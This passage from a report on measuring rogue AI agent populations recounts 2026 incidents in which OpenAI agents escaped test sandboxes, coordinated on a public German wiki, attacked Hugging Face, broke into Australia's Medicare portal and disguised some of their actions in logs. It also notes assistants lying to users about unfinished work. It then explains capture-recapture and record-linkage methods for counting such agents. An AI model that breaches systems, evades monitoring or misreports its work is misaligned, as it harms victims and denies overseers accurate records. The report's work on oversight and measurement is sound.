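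OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July and kept adding to its account. Ten days after the announcement, Thailand's national CERT relayed OpenAI's update that the agents had affected more outside organisations than the company first reported (ThaiCERT, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, 2026). A count that treated every CERT notice as a sighting would have recorded the same attack again.

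### What METR could count

METR put the number of agents at about 1,200 on the message board and about 700 in the attack. These are the most carefully documented figures for any of the incidents, and METR's investigators needed three visits to OpenAI to reach them. After the first visit, they still had questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data. After the second, they pointed out gaps, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August.

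The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board, but agents had also used other boards, and the data missed a small share of the activity. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions. All the tampering METR saw was small in scale, so it probably changed the totals little. But an analyst can't treat even a developer's own log as a complete record of what an agent did.

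METR had far too much text for people to read, so it left much of the analysis to AI agents that it called often unreliable. The investigators also misunderstood a word that kept appearing in the messages. They thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

The figure of 1,200 is also not a total for July, because METR concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. It left out the earlier misbehaviour during training and the agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Some of those agents ran on a different model.

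### The German wiki and the volunteers

Other OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming site that anyone can edit, to swap answers and tips. A moderator was the first person known to have noticed, but took the posts for spam. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, the agents began posting on 24 May and the moderator started cleaning up on 2 June. The agents then made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst at the start of July. Outside researchers didn't uncover what had happened until late August, according to TechSpot.

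The researchers, who call themselves the Nightingale collective, published on 4 September. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they counted 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-given names.

OpenAI had known about the wiki but not announced it. According to SiliconANGLE, the company explained that the Hugging Face attack had gone through the usual process for security breaches, while the wiki looked like another example of misbehaviour it had already described in its research. As a result, only the attack got a prompt public report. OpenAI added that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such misbehaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, asked whether the company had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. If it had, US and EU officials would have been basing their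 counts on different information.

Volunteers extended the researchers' list within hours. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher, gave the published data to an AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. His group of volunteers traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported 12 or more, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, citing Reuters, reported ten beyond the wiki.

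A high-school chemistry site appears in all three accounts, so adding the lists together would count it three times. The number of websites is also a poor measure of activity. Agents made close to 30 edits on the chemistry site and requested a single page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, but each site counts as one.

Public incident databases can add errors. The OECD runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries, which it says do not represent its official views. The monitor has at least three entries for DseWiki. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the episode in spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) has it starting in May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) merges the DseWiki episode with the Hugging Face attack, which researchers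 attribute to a separate swarm, according to Nolan. A tally of these entries by date would place rogue agents two or three years too early.

### Governments that heard from the developers

In June an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The portal's owner, an agency called Services Australia, did not notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament:

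- 19 June: the agent gets into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m., Australian eastern time.
- 12 August: by this date OpenAI has documented the breach, after searching through billions of test and training runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: staff find the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
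- 15 September: the agency confirms the weakness.
- 19 September: by this date the news has reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre learned of the June breach of the Medicare portal on 15 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September. A monthly count published in July or August would have left the breach out, and whoever kept the series would have had to add it to the June figure later.

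Even the date of an incident can depend on the time zone of whoever records it. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, written when the news broke, gives 18 June. That was the date in California, where OpenAI is based, but it was already the next day for the victim. A breach at the same hour on 1 July, victim's time, would have fallen in June for the developer and in July for the victim.

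The number of Australian cases also depends on what counts as a case. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that OpenAI notified four Australian government bodies. The government announced one breach, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agents' visits to three other public bodies' sites appeared entirely normal. But according to the timeline from the tabled documents, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare. Australia would therefore contribute one case if only breaches count, two if failed attempts also count, and four if ordinary visits count as well.

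India's national CERT, CERT-In, was just as dependent on the companies. ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026) describes its advisory of 15 October, titled "AI Agents as Attack Vectors". The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data* quotes CERT-In as having received "multiple voluntary disclosures" from developers whose agents had reached Indian organisations' live systems. None of those organisations had noticed. NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* points out that Indian organisations must report an incident within six hours of noticing it, so the reporting period never began for these victims.

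Victims can notice rogue agents, as Hugging Face did, but CERT-In was describing cases that developers had found and chosen to disclose. Any attack that a victim had reported as an ordinary break-in would be elsewhere in CERT-In's files.

CERT-In separated the developers' disclosures from attacks in which criminals used AI agents, which its own staff had found by searching for threats. A count would need this distinction. CERT-In named no companies in the disclosed cases and gave no total. Stolen logins would be a poor thing to count because, by CERT-In's description, agents in the disclosed incidents found and used the same exposed login in separate operations (Aryan, *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*).

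### Totals that kept changing

On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of outside organisations about its agents' behaviour. It later raised the figure to more than 100, covering notices sent through 26 September, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. The two cut-off dates are about a day apart, and most of the known activity had happened months earlier. The increase therefore reflects OpenAI's work reviewing the activity and sending notices, and is almost no evidence of whether rogue agents were becoming more common.

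The total is likely to rise further. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data and expected the search to take months. OpenAI told ITPro that it was prioritizing the most severe cases but also examining milder ones, such as spam. If later notices cover milder cases, the definition of a countable case will in effect loosen as the total grows.

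Anthropic's total changed because of a search error. In July it reported three incidents after using an AI agent to scan 141,000 transcripts, but the agent had missed a set from tests that had internet access. Staff found the missing transcripts in August only because METR, an outside organisation, had asked for records. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

Testing firms also hold evidence. According to Tom's Guide, the incidents at Google and Meta and the first three at Anthropic all happened in tests involving one firm, Irregular, so Irregular may have had evidence about three developers. The newsletter Big Technology reports that a third party, rather than Meta, discovered the break-in by Meta's model. Two outside testers also identified cases involving OpenAI's models. Including testers would make a count more complete, but the tester, the developer and the victim could then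 all report the same case.

### Why the numbers don't combine

| Unit | Published number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 1,200, of which about 700 joined the attack | OpenAI's message board, 8–13 July (METR) |
| Self-given names | 3,700 | DseWiki, about six weeks (Ars Technica) |
| Messages and files | More than 70,000 | OpenAI's message board, 8–13 July (METR) |
| Messages | About 18,000 | DseWiki, about six weeks (Ars Technica) |
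| Websites | 10, at least 12, at least 14 | Overlapping lists from September (ITPro, Nolan, Axios) |
| Organisations notified | More than 100 | OpenAI's notices through 26 September (Tom's Guide) |
| Organisations broken into | 3 | Google's models in one test in May (Tom's Guide) |
| Incidents | 3, later 4 | Anthropic's models in security tests (ITPro) |
| Disclosures | "Multiple" | Indian organisations (The Indian Express) |

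METR's figures work out at about 58 messages and files per agent. At that rate, about 310 agents would have written the wiki's 18,000 messages. If every name on the wiki belonged to a different agent, there were 3,700 agents, about twelve times as many. We can't tell from the published totals which estimate is closer, because one agent can use several names and several agents can share one.

Incidents vary even more in size. One agent broke into the Medicare portal and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, but each counts as one incident. Google's test in May is one incident if we count tests and three if we count companies.

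Adding the rows together would also count some events more than once. OpenAI's list of more than 100 organisations includes the four Australian bodies. It may also include some of the Indian organisations and volunteers' websites, but this can't be confirmed because CERT-In named no organisations and OpenAI published only anonymised summaries.

### Counting without an owner

OpenAI and Anthropic could search their own logs without anyone's permission, and their totals still changed. A self-sustaining population of agents would have no owner with that access. Its logs would be on rented or hijacked machines and might disappear with them, so nobody could correct January's figure in August, as Anthropic did. METR's completeness check, which matched messages to the actions behind them, would also be impossible without the transcripts.

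A self-sustaining population might still be easier to count in one respect, because an agent that rented its own machines would leave account and payment records. OpenAI's agents mostly had free use of their developer's machines, so the 2026 incidents provide very little evidence of what payment firms or registrars would notice. The developers were also searching after the fact for behaviour they had not expected. A provider that knew what to look for and checked every week might produce steadier figures.

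Outsiders also found a lot without any logs. The Nightingale researchers reconstructed some 18,000 messages from a public website, and the volunteers found more sites within hours. Big Technology reports that researchers at Transluce, which studies AI systems, found signs of AI agents on websites run by the US Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as well as a failed attempt by OpenAI-linked agents on an Education Department office. When the volunteers' list had reached 14 sites, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Public data can therefore expose gaps in a developer's account whether or not the developer is willing to disclose information.

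These successes came in large part because the agents wrote on public pages so that other agents could find them, and used distinctive names that were easy to search for. An agent that worked alone or talked to others over a private channel would leave no such traces. Most of the volunteers' finds consisted of a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not trace most of the new sites to any company. They could read the messages but could not tell how many agents had written them or whether any of those agents were still running.

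The outsiders' lists could be more useful if compared with the developers'. If OpenAI released the names of the organisations it notified, or let a trusted third party compare them with the volunteers' 14 websites, an analyst could count how many appear on both lists. The smaller the overlap, the more affected sites both searches would probably have missed.

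## Matching records and estimating the agents nobody reported

To compare OpenAI's list of notified organisations with the volunteers' list of websites, an analyst would first decide which entries refer to the same organisation, then use the overlap to make an estimate. The same two steps could produce an estimate of the rogue population from the accounts that cloud providers and payment firms flag. Census offices and biologists have used both steps for decades, but rogue agents, unlike the people and animals counted that way, can copy themselves and change names at will.

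### Identifiers that two holders share

Record linkage is simple when two holders have stored the same identifier. For instance, a registrar and a CERT may both have a record of the same domain name. Many pairs of holders have no such identifier in common. The IP addresses in the table are numbers that identify connections to the internet.

| Pair of holders | What they might share | When it fails |
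|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider and payment processor | Card token, or the amount and time of a charge | The agent pays in cryptocurrency, or each firm has its own token for the card |
| Cloud provider and registrar | Email address, card token, or the IP address a domain points to | The agent uses a new email address and card each time, or has no domain |
| Cloud provider and CERT | IP address and time of the attack | The victim gave no exact time, and the address now belongs to another customer |
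| Registrar and CERT | Domain name | The attack involved no domain |
| Cloud provider and stablecoin issuer | Wallet address | Another company collected the payment, so the provider never saw the wallet |
| Card network and stablecoin issuer | Usually nothing | One files by card and the other by wallet |
| Card network and CERT | Usually nothing | Victims don't know which card paid for the machine that attacked them |

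A third holder can sometimes link records held by two others. If a victim gives a CERT an IP address, the cloud provider can look up the account that was using it and the card linked to that account. The card network could then recognise the agent, but only if the cloud provider takes part.

Holders can also describe the same thing in incompatible ways. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared eight feeds that list malicious files by their hashes, short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. The feeds used different formulas, so one file could have several fingerprints. The researchers had to convert them all to one type, and for one feed they could convert the hashes of only 3 of 267 files.

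When no exact identifier is available, analysts combine several weaker ones. For each field, they ask how much more often it agrees between two records of the same agent than between records of different agents. If the time zone agrees for 90 per cent of true matches and 10 per cent of other pairs, agreement multiplies the odds of a match by 9. If the exact amount charged agrees for 95 per cent of true matches and 0.1 per cent of other pairs, agreement multiplies the odds by 950. Together they multiply the odds by 8,550, as long as the two fields are unrelated.

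Record matching works less well for agents than for people. Two copies of one agent may run the same software and rent the same type of machine for the same price, so the records of separate instances can agree in nearly every field.

The analyst then has to choose how strong the evidence must be to link two records. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) lists the usual further steps, including having people resolve doubtful pairs and limiting each record to one match. The one-match limit would be wrong for cards and cloud accounts because one card can pay for several accounts, as in the example of 120 instances.

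Some links will be wrong under any matching rules. A missed match counts the same agent twice, and a false match merges two agents into one. Organizations that hold the records may be able to compare scrambled identifiers without revealing their customers to each other, but this can't fill in identifiers missing from a record. Official identity numbers for agents would help only if rogue agents used them.

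### From an overlap to an estimate

Suppose that cloud providers flag 60 accounts as rogue and payment firms flag 40, and that 12 accounts are on both lists. Together they have found 88 different accounts. To estimate how many they have both missed, the analyst looks at the payment firms' 40 accounts and sees that the clouds had also caught 12 of them, or 30 per cent. If the clouds caught 30 per cent of all rogue accounts, then their 60 must come from a total of 200. With n1 and n2 as the lengths of the lists and m as the number on both:

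estimate = n1 × n2 / m = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

So there would be 112 accounts that nobody had flagged. This method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to count fish by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation for the Quantification of Modern Slavery* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces similar reasoning back to an estimate of London's population in 1661.

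The method is attractive here because it requires no master file and the 30 per cent estimates the clouds' coverage multiplied by their detection rate. The result is still a number of accounts, not instances.

An overlap of 12 is also small enough for chance to affect the estimate. Even if the method is otherwise sound, a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent range of about 140 to 320.

Linkage errors can do more damage than luck:

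| Matching | Accounts on both lists | Different accounts found | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 88 | 200 |
| Half of the matches missed | 6 | 94 | 400 |
| 12 false matches added | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Missing six matches raises the number of accounts found by 7 per cent and doubles the estimate. A low false-match rate is enough to produce the third row. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 possible pairs, and 2,388 of them are not matches. Software that wrongly links only 0.5 per cent of those will add about 12 false matches. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) defines the missed-match rate as a share of the true matches and the false-match rate as a share of the non-matching pairs. In this example, a false-match rate of 0.5 per cent therefore distorts the estimate by as large a factor as a missed-match rate of 50 per cent.

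If the analyst knows the error rates, the overlap can be corrected:

true overlap ≈ (links found − false links) / (1 − share of matches missed)

With six links, none of them false, and half of the matches missed, this gives 12 again. Račinskij (2020), in *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation*, proposes a corrected estimate with its own margin of error, which also helps to decide how many records people should recheck. The other two methods are meant to save work. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* skips deciding whether each pair of records matches and needs only the parameters of the linkage model. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* infers the accuracy of the links from the number of links each record has. All of these methods need records that contain some trace of the connection. If an agent uses a new email address, card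 and machine for every account, the records may contain nothing on which to base a correction.

### Agents that copy themselves, move and hide

Rogue agents could violate all four textbook assumptions behind the formula: that records are matched correctly, that the population is closed, that the lists are independent, and that every member has the same chance of being listed.

A closed population has no arrivals or departures while the holders compile their lists. Suppose cloud providers flag 60 of 200 rogue accounts. Before the payment firms start looking, half of the 200 accounts close and 100 new ones open. The payment firms then flag a fifth of the 200 accounts now open, or 40. Only 30 of the cloud providers' 60 are still open, and the payment firms flag a fifth of those, so 6 accounts appear on both lists. Multiplying the list sizes and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of 60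 × 40 / 6 = 400, but at most 200 accounts were open at once and only 300 existed over the whole period.

Arrivals or departures alone distort the estimate less. If accounts only open between the two lists, the formula estimates the population at the time of the later list, and if they only close, it estimates the population at the time of the earlier one. But an agent that copies itself and moves when a provider shuts it down causes both arrivals and departures.

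Holders could reduce the problem by listing only the accounts active on one agreed day. The lists would then be much shorter, and might overlap by only one or two accounts, which is too few for a useful estimate. If both lists cover the same full month instead, the estimate is closer to the number of agents that ran at some point in the month than to the number running at once. In the earlier example of 300 starts a month and three-day lifetimes, about 330 agents run at some point in the month and about 30 run at once.

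Independence means that being on one list doesn't change an agent's chance of being on the other. Payment firms and cloud providers affect each other's lists. When a cardholder disputes a charge, the cloud provider hears about it and may flag the account, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. When a cloud provider closes an account early, the payments stop before a bank can notice them, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. Binette and Steorts consider effects like these possibly the most serious problem left after analysts account for differences between individuals.

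Those differences break the assumption of equal chances. Suppose 100 of the 200 accounts belong to careless agents and 100 to careful ones. Each careless agent's account has a 60 per cent chance of appearing on the clouds' list and a 40 per cent chance of appearing on the payment firms' list, while the careful agents' accounts never appear on either. The clouds still flag 60 accounts and the payment firms 40, but the overlap is now 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24. The estimate is therefore 60 × 40 / 24 = 100, which covers all the careless agents' accounts but none of the careful agents'.

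Binette and Steorts prove that with two lists, differences in how easy individuals are to find push the estimate down. In one of their examples, the two lists together contain 20 per cent of the population, and the estimate is five-ninths of the true number.

In principle, only one list has to give every rogue account the same chance of appearing. Cloud providers could achieve this by inspecting accounts at random, and the formula would then work even if the payment firms caught only careless agents. But rogue accounts may be very rare. If there were 30 among a million, inspecting 100,000 accounts at random would find about three. Random inspection would also miss agents on hijacked hardware. At best, capture-recapture estimates the number of agents that could have appeared on the lists, and it can't measure how many others there are.

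Holders must also be right about the accounts they flag. If 20 of the clouds' 60 accounts belong to innocent customers and none of those 20 are in the overlap, the correct estimate is 40 × 40 / 12, or about 133. The detector described earlier, which raised about 1,000 false alarms for every 27 correct ones, would make the estimate far too high unless someone checked the alarms first.

### What a third list adds

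With two lists, an analyst has to assume that they are independent. A third list makes it possible to measure whether they are. Suppose there are 200 rogue accounts and that the clouds and payment firms have 24 in common because they pass warnings to each other. The two-list estimate is 100. A CERT then independently receives reports about a quarter of all the accounts, which makes 50. Three lists sort the accounts into seven visible groups:

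| On which lists | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Clouds only | 27 |
| Payment firms only | 12 |
| CERT only | 31 |
| Clouds and payment firms | 18 |
| Clouds and CERT | 9 |
| Payment firms and CERT | 4 |
| All three | 6 |

The holders have now found 107 accounts. The analyst can see that the clouds and payment firms overlap more than they should, since the clouds caught 24 of the payment firms' 40 accounts but only 15 of the CERT's 50. The usual model allows for a connection between any two lists, but assumes that the connection between two of them is equally strong for accounts that are on the third list and accounts that aren't. Under that assumption:

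accounts on no list = (27 × 12 × 31 × 6) / (18 × 9 × 4) = 93

The total is 107 + 93 = 200, which is correct.

If the population also included 100 very careful agents that appear on none of the lists, all seven numbers would stay the same. The estimate would still be 200, but the true total would be 300, and no statistical test on those numbers could distinguish the two cases. Binette and Steorts show that this problem is general. Any method must assume how the share of the population on no list relates to the pattern among members on at least one, and the lists can't be used to check that assumption.

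Adding more lists does not always improve the estimate much. Binette and Steorts modelled a population in which three-quarters of the members were on no list and some were slightly easier to find than others. Their estimates were about half the true number. Adding a third list to the first two reduced the error significantly, but adding three more made almost no difference.

### The dispute over modern slavery

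Governments have based policy on this method, though statisticians still disagree about whether they should. In the UK, lists for 2013 from the police, local authorities, other public bodies, charities and the public contained 2,744 different potential victims of modern slavery. Only 221 of them (8 per cent) were on more than one list. The Home Office used those overlaps to estimate that there were between 10,000 and 13,000 potential victims in total. The estimate was part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

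In 2019 Whitehead and colleagues challenged such estimates, and researchers behind several of the main studies replied. They disagreed about whether the assumptions were sound and how robust and accurate the results were. Binette and Steorts point out that epidemiologists had almost the same argument twenty years earlier. In the 19th century, the statistician Adolphe Quetelet gave up a similar method for the census after a critic questioned its assumptions.

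Supporters of the method reply that ordinary surveys can't reach victims, so there may be no other way to estimate their number. *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019) argues that good estimates are crucial for policy and make the public and politicians aware of the problem.

The critics' worry about robustness is well supported. One estimation program has a setting for how much evidence it requires before including a connection between two lists. The UK data gave a range of 10,000 to 15,000 with the setting its developers used, but Binette and Steorts got 10,000 to 30,000 with a very slightly stricter one. They recommend publishing the results for all reasonable settings unless there is a strong reason to prefer one.

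Binette and Steorts also tested accuracy by treating everyone on one list as a population of known size and estimating that size from the other lists. For example, UK local authorities had listed 94 people, of whom 40 were also on another list, so a good method should estimate a total of about 94 from those 40. In 11 tests, one of which they set aside as an outlier, the 95 per cent ranges from the best of four methods contained the true number 90 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the worst. The typical estimate was between 14 and 39 per cent too low, depending on the method.

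Binette and Steorts call these results highly encouraging, and the results do show that the method can work on real records. But everyone in the test populations had been found by at least one organisation, so the test leaves out the people whom nobody finds, as Binette and Steorts acknowledge. This gap would probably be larger for rogue agents, since an agent can deliberately avoid whatever gets other agents listed.

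### What botnet researchers learned about counting

The closest evidence from computing comes from botnets, networks of infected computers (bots) that a criminal controls remotely. Like rogue agents, bots multiply, move and change addresses. In *Just How Big is Your Botnet?*, Rajab, Monrose and colleagues (2007) collected data for 300 days from 472 of the chat channels that criminals used to command their bots.

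Rajab and colleagues counted 1,153,371 bots by user name and 426,279 by IP address. Neither number allowed for bots that belonged to more than one botnet. One reason to distrust the higher figure is that criminals sometimes ordered a bot to open extra connections, called clones, under new names. Rajab and colleagues found 2,383,500 clones in 20 botnets with a total of about 130,000 bots, or about 18 clones per bot. About a tenth of the clones connected to new botnet servers, where they could be mistaken for additional infected machines. Criminals also moved bots temporarily from one botnet to another, so the same machine could be counted in both.

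The period counted mattered just as much. Rajab and colleagues found that some botnets had infected more than 100,000 machines over their lifetime but usually had only a few thousand online at once. A news report could truthfully give either number as the botnet's size.

A team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, got a much better view of a botnet called Torpig by taking control of it for ten days in early 2009 (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009, *Your Botnet is My Botnet*). The team registered domain names that the infected machines were going to contact, so each machine contacted the team's server and sent an identifier based on its hard disk.

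Some machines probably shared even this identifier, because in 2,079 cases reports with the same identifier differed in details such as the operating system. The researchers therefore combined the identifier with four other fields, which raised the count from 180,835 to 182,914. They then removed 114 machines that seemed to belong to other researchers and curious outsiders, leaving 182,800.

In the same ten days, 1,247,642 IP addresses contacted the server, almost seven times the number of machines. Internet providers regularly give their customers new addresses, and one infected machine had 694 of them. An analyst who linked records by address would miss hundreds of matches for that machine. Linking by address would also produce false matches, because 9,336 of the machines shared 2,753 addresses. Homes and offices often put several computers behind one connection.

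Because these errors vary by country, counting addresses gave the wrong ranking as well as the wrong total. Germany had more than twice as many addresses as the United States (325,816 to 158,209) but less than half as many infected machines (24,413 to 54,627). Counting rogue agents by address could produce the same effect if one cloud provider changed its customers' addresses more often than another.

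The number of addresses was closer to the number of machines over shorter periods. It was within 1.3 per cent over an hour, but differed by 36.5 per cent over a day. Torpig was also far from a closed population. Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that about 49,000 machines became infected during the ten days, roughly as many as were online at a typical moment.

More recent work tries to correct for changing addresses. Böck, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, use data on how long each internet provider lets its customers keep an address. If customers keep an address for d days and researchers watch for T days, then:

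estimated machines = addresses seen × d / (d + T)

If a provider changes its customers' addresses daily, the number of addresses seen over a week is multiplied by 1/8, so 800 addresses would mean about 100 machines. When customers keep addresses for different lengths of time, the researchers average this fraction. For two real botnets watched for 28 days, they estimate that the method was 51.6 and 69.1 per cent more accurate than the best earlier method.

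An internet provider changes IP addresses on a fairly predictable schedule unrelated to the infection. A rogue agent that opens a new account after each shutdown has no such schedule, and it may move faster when defenders become more active. Böck and colleagues' correction would therefore work better for agents on hijacked home devices than for agents that rent machines.

When many numbers are defensible, people can choose the one that suits them. In 2011 the EU's cybersecurity agency warned that estimates of botnet size were unreliable, partly because people had a strong incentive to exaggerate them, according to eWeek's *Botnet sizes exaggerated to gain more funding for defenses*.

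### How little security lists overlap

Capture-recapture needs lists that overlap, and lists of cyber threats mostly don't. Li and colleagues studied 47 feeds of suspicious IP addresses from December 2017 to July 2018. Among feeds about botnets, malware, spam and attempts to exploit software flaws, more than 97 per cent of the addresses in each category appeared on only one feed. The figure was 88 per cent for password guessing and 73 per cent for scanning, in which a machine probes many others for weaknesses.

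Feeds of malicious addresses may overlap little because the number of addresses is enormous and each feed records a tiny part of it. They may also cover different places, in which case they would rarely overlap however many addresses there were. The formula gives a large population estimate in either case, and it gives no estimate when two feeds have no addresses in common.

For scanning, Li and colleagues could compare the feeds with a better source, a network telescope. This is a large block of mostly unused addresses, so a machine that contacts many of them is probably scanning the internet. Over three months, a telescope with more than 16 million addresses recorded 20,674,149 scanners. The scanning feeds together listed 425,286 addresses, of which 363,799 were also in the telescope's data. The feeds therefore listed less than 2 per cent of the scanners that the telescope recorded.

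With these numbers, the formula gives an estimate of about 24 million scanning addresses. That is probably too low, because machines that scanned heavily were more likely to be in the feeds and would also be easiest for the telescope to detect, which is the same problem as with careless agents. The number of machines could still be far lower than 24 million, since one machine can use several addresses.

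Paying for better data doesn't solve the problem. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial services. Subscriptions to such services cost about $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors said they were tracking the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 2.5 to 4.0 per cent of the indicators for those groups came from both vendors, depending on the type of indicator.

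Matching the groups was difficult because each vendor invents its own names. One group may be called Deep Panda in one report and APT19 in another. Using a public list of aliases, the researchers could assign only about 30 per cent of all indicators to a listed group. When both vendors reported the same indicator, one reported it about a month after the other on average. If cloud providers and payment firms had a similar delay, they would often list the same agent in different months, and a monthly comparison would miss the match.

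Bouwman and colleagues also compared the vendors' whole feeds for August to December 2018 and found 44 indicators in common. Their percentages imply that one vendor had about 340 indicators and the other about 3,400, so the formula gives a total of around 26,000. The formula gives about 64 million if we instead compare the larger vendor with four free feeds, which had 187,996 indicators in October and shared only 10 with that vendor.

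The second total is about 2,400 times the first, even though both calculations use the same vendor's list. The free feeds contained only IP addresses, covered one month and mostly recorded common attacks, while the vendors also listed domains and files and concentrated on particular groups. The same problem would arise if cloud providers listed every account that broke their rules and payment firms listed only stolen cards. Even if they matched every record correctly, their estimate could be unrelated to the number of rogue agents.

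## Keeping the count comparable from month to month

A count can be far too low and still show whether the rogue population is growing, as long as holders report the same share of it every month. Holders will also count some records by mistake, so the formula for the reported number needs another term, F. With C as the reported count, c as coverage, d as the detection rate and N as the population:

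C = c × d × N + F

F is the number of false positives, which are records that holders count even though they belong to innocent customers or to an agent already counted. Analysts see only C, so to read a trend they need to know how c, d and F have changed.

### Three ways to misread a count

Suppose that holders recognise every rogue agent they cover and never make a mistake, so d = 1 and F = 0. Coverage can still mislead:

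| What happens | Population | Coverage | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new cloud provider joins the count | stays at 1,000 | 40% → 60% | 400 → 600 |
| Half of the covered agents move to a firm outside the count | stays at 1,000 | 40% → 20% | 400 → 200 |
| The population shrinks while a new provider joins | 1,000 → 700 | 40% → 60% | 400 → 420 |

If a provider joins and the number of agents stays the same, the count rises by 50 per cent. If agents move out of view, the count halves even though none has stopped. If a provider joins while the population falls by 30 per cent, the count still rises by 5 per cent, because coverage grows by a factor of 1.5 and 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05.

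A change in the detection rate has the same effect as a change in coverage. Axios reported in September that the number of websites known to have hosted agents' posts had risen to at least 14. The number rose because volunteers had started searching and found sites the agents had already used.

False positives can hide a real change in the count or create the appearance of one. The detector described earlier raised 27 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If the rogue population doubled, the total would rise from about 1,027 to 1,054, or less than 3 per cent. If false alarms increased by 10 per cent, the total would rise by about 100.

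An analyst who knows c × d only roughly can still tell which changes in the count are too large to result from a change in c × d alone. If the product is between 20 and 30 per cent in both months, it may have changed by a factor of up to 1.5. Leaving false positives aside, the population could then have shrunk even if the count rose by 40 per cent, but it must have at least doubled if the count tripled.

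### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs the Loss of Control Observatory, one of the few public series on misbehaving AI, with funding from AISI. The Observatory's evidence comes from X, where people post screenshots of AI systems doing things they shouldn't.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI together with words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for evidence that an AI had acted against people's intentions or hidden what it was doing, and 895 scored at least 5.

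After merging posts about the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents. There were 65 in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. Merging was necessary because 112 of the 895 posts were about a single case in which an agent deleted a user's emails. But the software also wrongly merged six separate cases of Claude deleting data into one incident, which the researchers had to split again.

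The rise in incidents could have had three causes: people posted more, people used agents more, or each agent became more likely to misbehave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the first. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI rose by 30 to 40 per cent, depending on the calculation. Both grew much less than incidents did. In a statistical model of the daily figures, incidents grew by about 47 per cent a month, or about 27 per cent after adjusting for the volume of both kinds of post.

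General chatter about AI therefore explains part of the rise but probably not most of it. These comparisons don't fully settle what caused the rise, because people may also have become better at documenting bad behaviour. After a story like the deleted emails spreads, a developer who would once have ignored a missing file may save a screenshot and post it. More posts would then score 5 or higher even if agents behaved as before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that greater attention to high-quality evidence could have contributed.

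They could not separate more use from worse behaviour. That would require the number of interactions in which a model could have misbehaved but didn't, and only AI companies have anything close to that figure. Use was certainly growing. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) reports an estimate by the security firm Human Security that AI-driven internet traffic nearly tripled during 2025. Agent traffic grew much faster, though it was still a tiny share of the total.

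This second gap matters less for a population count. If more agents go rogue only because people are running more agents, the rogue population has still grown. A change in posting habits is more serious because it changes the count without changing the population.

The Observatory's incidents also differ from the cases this report aims to count. Most were minor, and 516 of the 698 scored 5, the lowest qualifying score. Many involved an assistant lying to its user about work it hadn't done. A self-sustaining agent has no user to post a screenshot, so the Observatory probably records almost none of them.

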